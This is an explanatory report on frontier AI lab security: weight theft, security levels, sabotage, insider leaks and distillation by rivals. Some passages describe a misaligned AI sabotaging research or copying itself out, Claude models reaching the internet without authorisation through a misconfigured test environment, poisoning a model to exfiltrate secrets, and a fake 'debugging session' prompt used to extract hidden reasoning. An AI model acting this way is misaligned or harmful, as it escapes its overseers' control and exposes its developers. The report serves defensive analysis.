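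The output limit is hard to combine with selling a model to the public. If a million people each received 50 tokens a second at the same moment (the user numbers are invented), the answers would come to 1.6 gigabits a second, and a thief with that much capacity could copy the trillion-parameter model in under an hour and a half. This difficulty may help explain what RAND called a "heated debate" among its experts about output limits. Some said a limit would hardly disturb legitimate work, and others said it would do severe harm. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open problem whether a company could run models for users at SL5 at all.

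A project can work within the limit more easily by sending out less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending out its answer, combining results, or putting the systems that need a lot of data in the same protected area as the weights.

### Encryption in use and isolated networks

Ordinary encryption protects weights stored on a disk or moving between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Anyone who controls the computer at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing closes most of this gap. Before anyone sends it the weights, the processor proves cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. It then works on the decrypted weights in a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read.

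RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right strategic next step, though in mid-2024 it wasn't yet ready for everyday use with large models. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips depends partly on a separate processor in the host computer, and makers of commercial chips don't claim their products resist physical attack. An attacker may also be able to leak data by combining several permitted operations. Chip companies need years to change a design, so an AI company that wants better protection in 2029 has to ask for it now.

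Daily Sabah reports that in December 2026 the NSA called unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though US officials said the risk wasn't immediate and widespread. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A thief might record encrypted weights today and decrypt them later, although old weights lose some of their value as newer models appear. It is safer never to send weights over an outside line.

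The draft SL5 standard is built around that idea. Researchers work on an air-gapped network, meaning one with no connection to the internet. The network contains weight enclaves, each in a single building, which hold the most sensitive weights and the machines that train or run them. Only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, so nobody can write and try out a program there. Researchers and AI models that run their own experiments can still work quickly on the rest of the isolated network.

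Offices and data centres at different sites can share the isolated network through encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Transfers between enclaves that exceed the outgoing limit have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They also aren't sure that two encryption devices could protect a long-distance link from a determined state.

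### People, chips and buildings

An air gap doesn't help much if a spy works inside it. Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff. The lowest requires a basic background check and the usual non-disclosure agreement. At the upper levels, investigators interview candidates and people who know them, and the project closely monitors how staff work with secret systems. Some restrictions continue after these staff leave the company. People below the highest level can enter the secure areas only with an escort, and at least two authorised people must be present there at all times.

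The draft describes this as the best imitation of a government security clearance that a private company can manage, but leaves open whether it is good enough. A company can't consult intelligence files on an applicant, for example, and has limited legal powers to investigate its own employees. Real clearances also have drawbacks. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the US process is too slow for the industry, and that the laboratories employ many foreign researchers whom they can't replace.

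A project can't vet the people who make its hardware. Someone who alters a chip during manufacture can give an intruder a way around every other protection, and ordinary components may carry hidden changes too. The draft therefore asks projects to keep lists of approved suppliers, to X-ray and test critical parts before first use, and to choose AI chips that detect tampering. Such a chip could respond by erasing the secrets it holds. RAND's SL5 is stricter and allows only hardware that the project makes itself or buys from an extremely reliable source. Very few projects could make their own AI chips, so most would have to trust a supplier.

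The buildings follow the construction rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms containing secret material. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and shielding stops equipment from leaking readable radio signals. Two interlocking doors at the entrance stop anyone from following an authorised person inside. No one may bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where staff leave secret material in the open, and within 15 minutes where it is locked away. Most of this is hard to add to a finished data centre, so a company that wants to reach SL5 in 2029 has to plan for it before building.

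### Tampering and sabotage

RAND's study covers theft and explicitly excludes attacks that corrupt or disable a model, both of which Thiergart and colleagues include.

Some protections against theft also help against tampering. A project can require several people to approve any change to the weights, allow only signed code to access them, and regularly compare its systems with a known good version. It can also compute a hash of the finished weights, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit. But a hash can't reveal that the weights were already bad when training ended, as they would be if someone had planted poisoned examples in the training data.

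To guard against poisoning, the draft standard requires a project to hold all outside data in a physically separate area until software has screened it, and to have people examine whatever the software flags. The same applies to code, images and prompts, since anything an AI reads might contain an attack. According to the standard, the best available screening doesn't work against sophisticated adversaries, and better methods would require research breakthroughs. The limit on outgoing data has no equivalent for poisoning, because a saboteur may need to get only a small amount of data in, whereas a thief has to move terabytes out.

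This makes integrity the weakest part of the defence, and it matters more as AI systems take over AI research. A model with a hidden flaw could pass it on to the next model it helps to build. Thiergart argued in 2025 that a rival would have more reason to sabotage the leader as this stage approaches, even if the rival had caught up and had little left to steal. Progress might be so fast that a project that lost weeks or months could never recover its position. Sabotage might be most effective when it is subtle, because a project that performs slightly worse than it should would waste a lot of computing power before anyone suspected sabotage.

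Other attacks stop the work. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, published a report on data centre security in April 2025. According to TIME, they describe an attack that would cost as little as $20,000 and could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year. The damage would be large relative to the cost because some components are hard to replace. Chinese factories make most or all of the world's supply of many critical parts, and buyers were already waiting years for some of them. The Harrises expect China to delay replacements if it believes the United States is close to superintelligence.

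The Harrises also heard about a theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre, and about a failed attack on another data centre that would have closed it for months. They visited one data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. Their evidence is hard to check because the public version of the report omits the details of the $20,000 attack and doesn't name the companies. But if the estimate is even roughly right, a cheap attack could eliminate a careful project's lead without anyone stealing anything. Edouard Harris warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites that they can't make secure enough.

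Protecting weights from theft can make them easier to lose. If a project keeps fewer copies in fewer places, an attacker has fewer to destroy. RAND's SL5 also rules out any way to recover lost encryption keys, since a thief could use it too, so a project that loses its keys loses its model. A careful project would want at least one well-guarded spare copy at another site, even though this adds to the risk of theft.

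The model itself may also be an attacker. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI that sabotages research or copies itself elsewhere as a kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against state attackers to help against it, but their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for it. Thiergart thinks no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and sees containment as a way to gain time.

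Isolation has already failed. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems on three occasions because a misconfigured test environment, run by an outside company, let them reach the internet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, writes that 141,006 test runs had this unintended access, and complains that Anthropic noticed only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. None of these models copied out its own weights. But an air gap requires the same kind of careful configuration that went wrong here, and it has to hold against people trying to break it.

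### Where the developers stand

Even the best public evidence on the leading companies' security is thin. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or getting solidly to SL3. She thought the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some others were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own impression, since nobody publishes such ratings.

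On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, was slightly harsher on the record, and Gupta quotes her as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". The Greek business site newmoney points out that the rating describes how well the companies could resist an attack and isn't a finding that anyone has stolen their models.

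If both estimates are about right, the two companies' security improved very little in a year and a half. They may have had to work hard just to maintain it, because they now have more staff, more data centres and more valuable models to protect. RAND had hoped for faster progress. In May 2024 it listed seven urgent measures, including fewer copies of the weights, fewer people authorised to access them and an insider-threat programme. None of the seven was in wide use, but RAND thought companies could introduce them all within a year.

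Anthropic broadly agrees with its critics about its current security. Gupta reports that in its August 2026 risk report, the company acknowledged that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods. It said it was investing in stronger protections and didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission about its own security is more credible than most corporate statements on the subject, since a company has little to gain by announcing that spies could steal from it. The claim about other developers is more convenient for Anthropic and harder for it to know.

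A commentary by ai.rud.is (2026) on the same report points out that the company's offline monitoring, which examines records of activity afterward, doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. This gap is consistent with a rating just below SL3, the level at which insider protection begins. The commentary also notes that Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which it offers by invitation only because of the model's hacking ability. The two differ in their classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole the public model's weights would therefore have the restricted model.

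OpenAI has disclosed less. A former researcher told the Harrises about two vulnerabilities that could have let a state steal its models. The researcher said that staff had reported one of them on the company's internal chat system and that nobody had fixed it for months. OpenAI told TIME that the claims appeared outdated and that a board committee oversees a rigorous security programme. The Harrises wrote that security at the leading laboratories had improved somewhat over the previous year but remained "completely inadequate" against states.

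Companies also make promises about future security. Since version 3, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separated what the company will do on its own from what it would like everyone to have to do, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On its own, Anthropic continues to apply its existing protections, which now have to cover insiders. It recommends that the whole industry meet RAND's SL4 and protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, but it hasn't promised to reach SL4 alone.

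Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's progress and have to rely on what the company tells them. Anthropic removes some passages from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. This is a reasonable precaution, but all full-time employees can read the complete text, including any spy among them.

In RAND's terms, Yudkowsky's "adequate" opsec is close to SL4, since a major government could still defeat either with a special effort. OpenAI and Anthropic are about one level below SL4, which is the difference between keeping out criminals and keeping out intelligence agencies.

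They fall short of his other opsec conditions as well. The SL5 draft leaves open whether a private company can screen its staff as thoroughly as he wanted, and a company that sells a model over the internet can't cut that model off from outside networks. It could isolate a model that it keeps to itself. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August risk report describes one such model, unnamed and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which the company intends only for internal use. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's value to come increasingly from internal research, and less from customers. The most dangerous models may then also be the easiest to isolate, provided that the company has built an isolated facility to hold them.

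## How research ideas leak through staff and documents

An isolated facility can keep a model's weights inside, but the people who designed the model take what they know home each day. The limit on outgoing data doesn't do much to protect research ideas either. At 1 megabit a second, a thief needs about 93 days to copy a trillion-parameter model but only 2.4 seconds to copy a 300-kilobyte document. That document could hold about 50,000 words of plain text, enough to explain most training methods.

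Research ideas are found in more places than model weights are. The same method may appear in the code, in a chat where two engineers argued about it, on a slide for the executives and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. A project can find and delete spare copies of a file, but it can't erase an idea from the memory of its staff or of a rival who has understood it.

RAND followed its 2024 study of model weights with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which addresses the harder problem of protecting research ideas. The newer study points out that a thief can use a stolen model at once, but can use a stolen method to improve every model they train from then on. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had stolen it before it was published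 could have made all its later models more useful.

A thief can gain a lot from stolen research ideas. By one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If a project made two years of progress at that rate in secret, a thief who got all of it could match the project's models with an eighth of the computing power they would otherwise have needed. After such a leak, a rival's shortage of chips protects the leader less. Even a thief without chips, data or skilled engineers could sell the ideas to someone who has them.

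Some ideas are hard to steal because they are long, such as a complete training system, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard. The attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is their example of a valuable idea simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

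### Routes open to every attacker

The researchers consulted 20 experts, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. They also held longer interviews with eight experts. They kept the five classes of attacker from the 2024 study, OC1 to OC5. The experts judged which attacks each class could carry out and which defences would help. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and used it to find security levels that were too weak or stronger than necessary.

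The resulting list has 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from the study of weights. Most of the six new ones require no hacking. A spy can watch or listen from outside the building, plant a recorder inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. Former employees can pass on what they know. A stranger at a conference can draw facts out of a researcher in a seemingly harmless conversation, a technique intelligence officers call elicitation. In the sixth, an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the attacker can reach.

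The experts thought several attacks were feasible even for amateurs, who RAND assumes have a few days and $1,000. These included using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, tampering with open-source software and learning from former employees. All of them depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts rated attacks through people and weak procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and the workshop participants consistently put human intelligence at the top of their list.

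Staff can leak research ideas by leaving them visible on a screen. In a 2016 experiment, white-hat hackers tried to pick up sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes. AI coding assistants are a newer risk, because one that can read all of a company's code may reveal some of it to an employee who isn't allowed to open the file.

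The panel was small and included only one expert in AI research. The published report has no table of the individual scores, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed about a particular attack. Its general finding about people and procedures is easier to trust than any precise ranking of the 44 vectors.

### What each level demands

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each builds on RAND's matching level for weights. A company can choose different levels for its ideas and its weights. If it thinks states mostly want the weights, it might protect those against states but its ideas only against opportunistic professionals.

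Compartmentalisation increases at each step after ISL1:

| Level | How the project divides its ideas | Other main additions |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No divisions | Non-disclosure agreements that cover ideas, test models kept off the public internet, intrusion detection |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | Encrypted devices, security training, an exit procedure for leavers, protection for whistleblowers |
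| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists, separate non-disclosure agreements and monitored transfers | Screening of new staff, software that flags unusual behaviour, no personal devices or USB drives |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys, software that tracks every copy, independent tests of each boundary | Two-person access, soundproof rooms, exit searches, limits on travel, reporting of personal relationships |
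| ISL5 | Separate buildings and suppliers, and nobody working in two top compartments at once | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly living quarters on site |

Yudkowsky's "adequate" grade for closure falls somewhere around ISL2 or ISL3.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company where one team has found a way to train models with much less computing power. Dr Chen, who works on training data for another team, needs to know how well the method works with different kinds of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the full method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop. At ISL2, she asks her manager, and the first team's leader sends her a summary that answers her question.

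From ISL3 upward she still gets a summary, but more slowly. An authorised colleague writes it, and it goes through a logged channel, which alerts the security team because the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. At ISL4 two people must approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5 she doesn't know who works on the method, and staff carry the summary on a removable drive to a handover point, with two people present.

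A summary is enough if Dr Chen knows what to ask, but it is much less useful if the next advance depends on somebody noticing how the method and the data fit together. At ISL5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. The researchers acknowledge that this is a problem because AI research often combines ideas from several areas. The separation can also keep safety staff from seeing work they ought to examine.

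The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, about compartments, and about the danger from insiders. They disagreed about physical protection and about restrictions that slow research. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while most from intelligence thought them essential against states. Few disputed that strong security was expensive or that it was necessary against capable attackers, so the argument was about whether a given company's ideas were worth the expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that judgment to each company. A project that expects a leak to help somebody build an unfriendly AI would accept far higher costs than one that fears losing customers.

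### A thousand people with the same secret

Even very loyal staff are a serious risk if there are enough of them. Suppose 1,000 people know a project's main methods, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance that nobody leaks that year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. For *n* people who each have an independent yearly chance *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *T*).

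| People who know | Yearly chance that each one leaks | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |

The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one. To hold the yearly risk to 10% with 1,000 people, each person's chance of leaking would have to be about 0.01%. That is roughly one leak per 10,000 person-years of employment, a rate so low that it would be hard to check whether screening had achieved it. Telling only 100 people would also hold the risk to about 10%, even if each still had a 0.1% chance of leaking, and is probably easier than finding people who are ten times as trustworthy.

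Often a project can't limit a method to so few people, since engineers have to know a method to use it. It can instead divide the knowledge, for example by putting the 1,000 people in ten compartments of 100, each of which knows a tenth of the methods. The chance that somebody leaks something is still 63%, but each leak reveals a tenth as much. The chance that all ten compartments leak in the same year is about one in 16 billion.

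That last number is unrealistically good, because some people, such as executives and senior researchers, have to know how the parts fit together. If 20 people can see all ten compartments and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of losing everything that year is about 2%. Almost all the risk of a complete leak comes from these 20 people, so the project should screen and protect them first.

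Compartments also do little to protect an idea that fits in a few sentences. If the 100 people in one compartment all know the most valuable method, the chance that it leaks this year is 9.5%, regardless of what happens in the other nine compartments.

The calculation treats leaks as independent, but one event can expose many people's knowledge at once. An intruder who breaks into a chat system that all ten compartments use doesn't need ten separate leaks. If the chance of such a break-in is 5% each year, the yearly chance of losing everything is at least 5%, however well the compartments otherwise work. This is why ISL4 adds separate encryption keys and ISL5 adds separate suppliers. For the same average risk per person, a year with no leaks is more likely when leaks tend to happen together, but the leaks that do happen are larger.

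Attackers such as spy services also look for the employees most likely to leak. Suppose 990 employees each have a 0.01% chance of leaking each year, and the other ten, who are angry or in debt, each have a 5% chance. The yearly chance of at least one leak is then about 46%, compared with about 9% without those ten. The number of such employees may rise suddenly if the company dismisses many people or its staff lose faith in its leaders. The whistleblower protection at ISL2 may help with some of them, since an employee who can report a problem internally has less reason to take it elsewhere.

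### Open access to code and chats

Even before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, some of its staff worried about how many people could see the company's work. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters (republished in The Indian Express) that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository. Anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their jobs. The company also kept much of its research documentation on Slack, a workplace chat service, and GitHub, a code-hosting site.

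OpenAI disputes part of this. It says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. It has also restricted access to sensitive research documents. According to one of Reuters' sources, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August 2026.

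The sources are anonymous, and some may have old quarrels with the company. But their description is close to ISL1 as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine it, where any employee's login gives access to every team's work. The researchers thought it likely that many AI developers had already introduced the ISL1 and ISL2 measures, or would want to. If the former staff are right, need-to-know sharing at OpenAI was weaker than those measures until recently.

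OpenAI's main code repository is large and confusing, which may once have given it some protection, because an intruder had to understand a lot of code before finding anything valuable. AI agents can now search it quickly. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the repository. They reported their findings, and OpenAI thanked them and says it has reduced the risk of similar attacks.

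In 2023, an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about its GPT-4 model. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only the Slack channels available to the whole company. This implies that staff had discussed GPT-4 in channels that every employee could read. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members, warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology.

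Anthropic has had a similar problem, though the details are disputed. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's spokesperson said the data included business contacts and basic account records, which sounds much less serious.

Both companies have kept a fairly open culture because it attracts researchers and helps them have ideas, and they also fear falling behind. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote publicly that with competition so intense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A careful project would face the same pressure and would lose some of its lead to either slower research or leaks.

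### Two cases in court

On 9 October 2026, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of hiding a thumb-sized recorder in a conference room used for leadership meetings and government briefings. Security staff found it on 30 September behind the television, wrapped in toilet paper. Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that investigators believe it had been there for two days. The recorder contained encrypted data, and it isn't clear whether it recorded any conversations.

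Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with using or attempting to use an electronic device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They haven't charged him with espionage or publicly established a motive. The Indian Express reported that he often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to hire him for an AI startup in the kingdom. His attorney denies that the case involves any foreign subterfuge. When Gulf News reported the charge in October, no court had yet tested the allegations. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

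A hidden recorder alone can do serious damage, because executives are likely to discuss which research directions are working, and an hour of conversation comes to about 9,000 words. Planted devices are one of the six attack vectors RAND added for ideas, and protecting the weights doesn't stop them. According to the court filing, Alfozan also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, it was a small example of how an internal assistant can help an insider look for information outside their own work.

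NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding, a former Google software engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account for almost a year, starting in May 2022. The files covered Google's AI chips and the systems that join thousands of chips into a supercomputer. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his reason, that the evidence didn't prove Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer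 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

The judge called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, although at the sentencing he also called it systematic and brazen. It still worked for a long time. Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his identification card to make it look as if he was at the office. His lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could read many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but if the lawyers were right about the access, many other people could have stolen those documents too.

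The law is also a fairly weak deterrent. Chhabria sentenced Ding above the standard range, which was zero to six months. A Chinese start-up had offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own firm. He circulated a company document that included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's computing platform.

### Staff who leave with nothing but their memory

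Prosecutors could show which files Ding had uploaded, but they would have had a much harder case against a researcher who copied nothing and joined a rival the following month.

People often move between AI companies, and some start their own. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Courts in California, where both companies have their headquarters, generally won't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Non-disclosure agreements still apply, but a company that suspects a former employee of breaking one has to show that its rival didn't find the same method independently.

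The employee may not mean any harm. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people who change jobs may not recognise that something they know is secret. Workshop participants also discussed the value of knowing what doesn't work. Someone who has watched an approach fail for six months at one company can save the next company those six months by saying that it doesn't look promising, and neither the employee nor the new employer might think of this as a leak.

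Most of the measures at the higher security levels do little about what departing staff remember. Hidden marks can help trace a leaked document, exit searches can find a USB drive, and an exit interview can remind people of their obligations. Compartments help more because they limit what each person has learned by the time they leave, and this may be the best argument for introducing them early. A project that sets them up after its staff have learned everything has to wait for that knowledge to go out of date.

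Departures also raise the risk of a leak, because former staff still know the secret. If 150 of the 1,000 people leave each year and their replacements learn the same methods, 1,450 people know them after three years. If each person has the same 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the yearly risk of a leak rises from 63% to 77%. The chance is probably higher for former staff who now work for a competitor.

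How much this matters depends on how long the methods stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If a project needs secrecy only for the few months after it first builds a dangerous system, few people will leave in that time, and the project could offer staff a lot of money to stay. But if Yudkowsky is right that safety must shape the design from the start, the project has to rely, for as long as the work takes, on the discretion of everyone who has ever worked on it.

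## What rivals can copy without breaking in

Even if nobody on the staff leaks anything, rivals can learn a lot from a company that sells access to its model. They can train their own model on its answers, study its products and read what it publishes. Sometimes they only need to hear that something works to know where to look, and sometimes they find the same method on their own.

### Training on another model's answers

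Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term "distillation" to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns. If the teacher gives a 70% chance that the next word is "river" and 20% that it is "lake", the student learns to give the same probabilities. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, so a rival trains its model to predict that text instead, and this is now called distillation too.

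CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes several ways to use the stronger model. Together they work roughly like this:

1. The rival picks the skills it wants, such as programming, and writes a large number of prompts that call for them.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the model shows.
3. It removes duplicates and mistakes, and can have the stronger model find them.
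4. It trains its own model to imitate the remaining answers, which developers call supervised fine-tuning.
5. It gives its own model hard problems and rewards good solutions, a form of reinforcement learning. The stronger model can judge work that is hard to mark, such as a whole program translated into another programming language.

The rival decides which answers to keep, so it can leave out every refusal.

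Step-by-step reasoning is especially useful training material, so many American developers hide it. Distillers try to trick the models into revealing it. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a prompt that told Claude it was in a debugging session and asked it to repeat its earlier reasoning word for word. Anthropic now has its models summarise their reasoning, which makes the reasoning harder to train on.

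A rival doesn't need much text to distil a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A service that sent 50 tokens a second to each of a million customers would put out that much in 80 seconds. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but a limit low enough to stop distillation would also stop the company from serving its customers.

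DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Epoch AI compares their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions:

| Model | Parameters used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
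| Small student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the small student does well on MATH, but on AIME it scores just over a third of what its teacher does. Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may do well on particular tests and worse in general, so the table may overstate their ability.

### The American accusation and China's reply

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They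 say distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and has made the companies' models faster and cheaper to develop.

American companies don't offer their models in China, so the distillers allegedly buy access through grey-market middlemen known as "transfer stations". They also share premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and their software switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

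In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that this comes to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion, or 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that R1's supervised fine-tuning is thought to have used. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

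The agencies advise American companies to look for suspicious use, subtly change their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limit almost at once. A provider can then show less reasoning, vary the style of its answers, or quietly switch the suspect to a weaker model. It can also add random noise to its outputs, though too much makes them less accurate. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers without knowing why.

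None of this stops a distiller who never contacts the provider. Tom's Hardware notes that developers can buy logs of ordinary customers' conversations through other companies' services. Distillers can also spread their requests across several cloud companies, so each sees only some of them. According to CNAS, Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the companies that made the models, which protects distillers as well as honest customers.

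At least one of the advisory's claims is doubtful. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3. But Epoch AI lists GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 as August 2025 releases and Sonnet 4.5 as a late September one, and DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions, and one error doesn't make the other allegations false, but that is a careless mistake in such a serious accusation.

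China rejected the charge the next day. The Commerce Ministry called it baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry also accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly on computing power. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Global Times, a state-run newspaper, complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence.

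American companies distil too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions Elon Musk's admission in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data. Kimi K2.5 has open weights, however, and the agencies object mainly to how the Chinese companies got access and to the terms of use they broke. That distinction matters for sanctions and lawsuits, but a careful project whose models are distilled loses part of its lead either way.

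### What products and papers reveal

Companies publish research partly to attract good staff, and their rivals read it. Chinese and American companies learn from each other this way. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3, its 2026 model, describes new designs for the attention mechanism, which Moonshot says made scaling about 2.5 times more efficient than in Kimi K2. American companies, which publish less, can now try these designs.

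A company that publishes nothing still has to show customers what its product does. Outsiders can measure how fast a model answers to guess its size. Epoch AI did so with OpenAI's "mini" models and concluded that they plausibly had several times fewer parameters than the full versions. A new feature also shows rivals what customers will soon expect from them.

The news that something works can be valuable even without details. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had shown it was possible. Its example from AI is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

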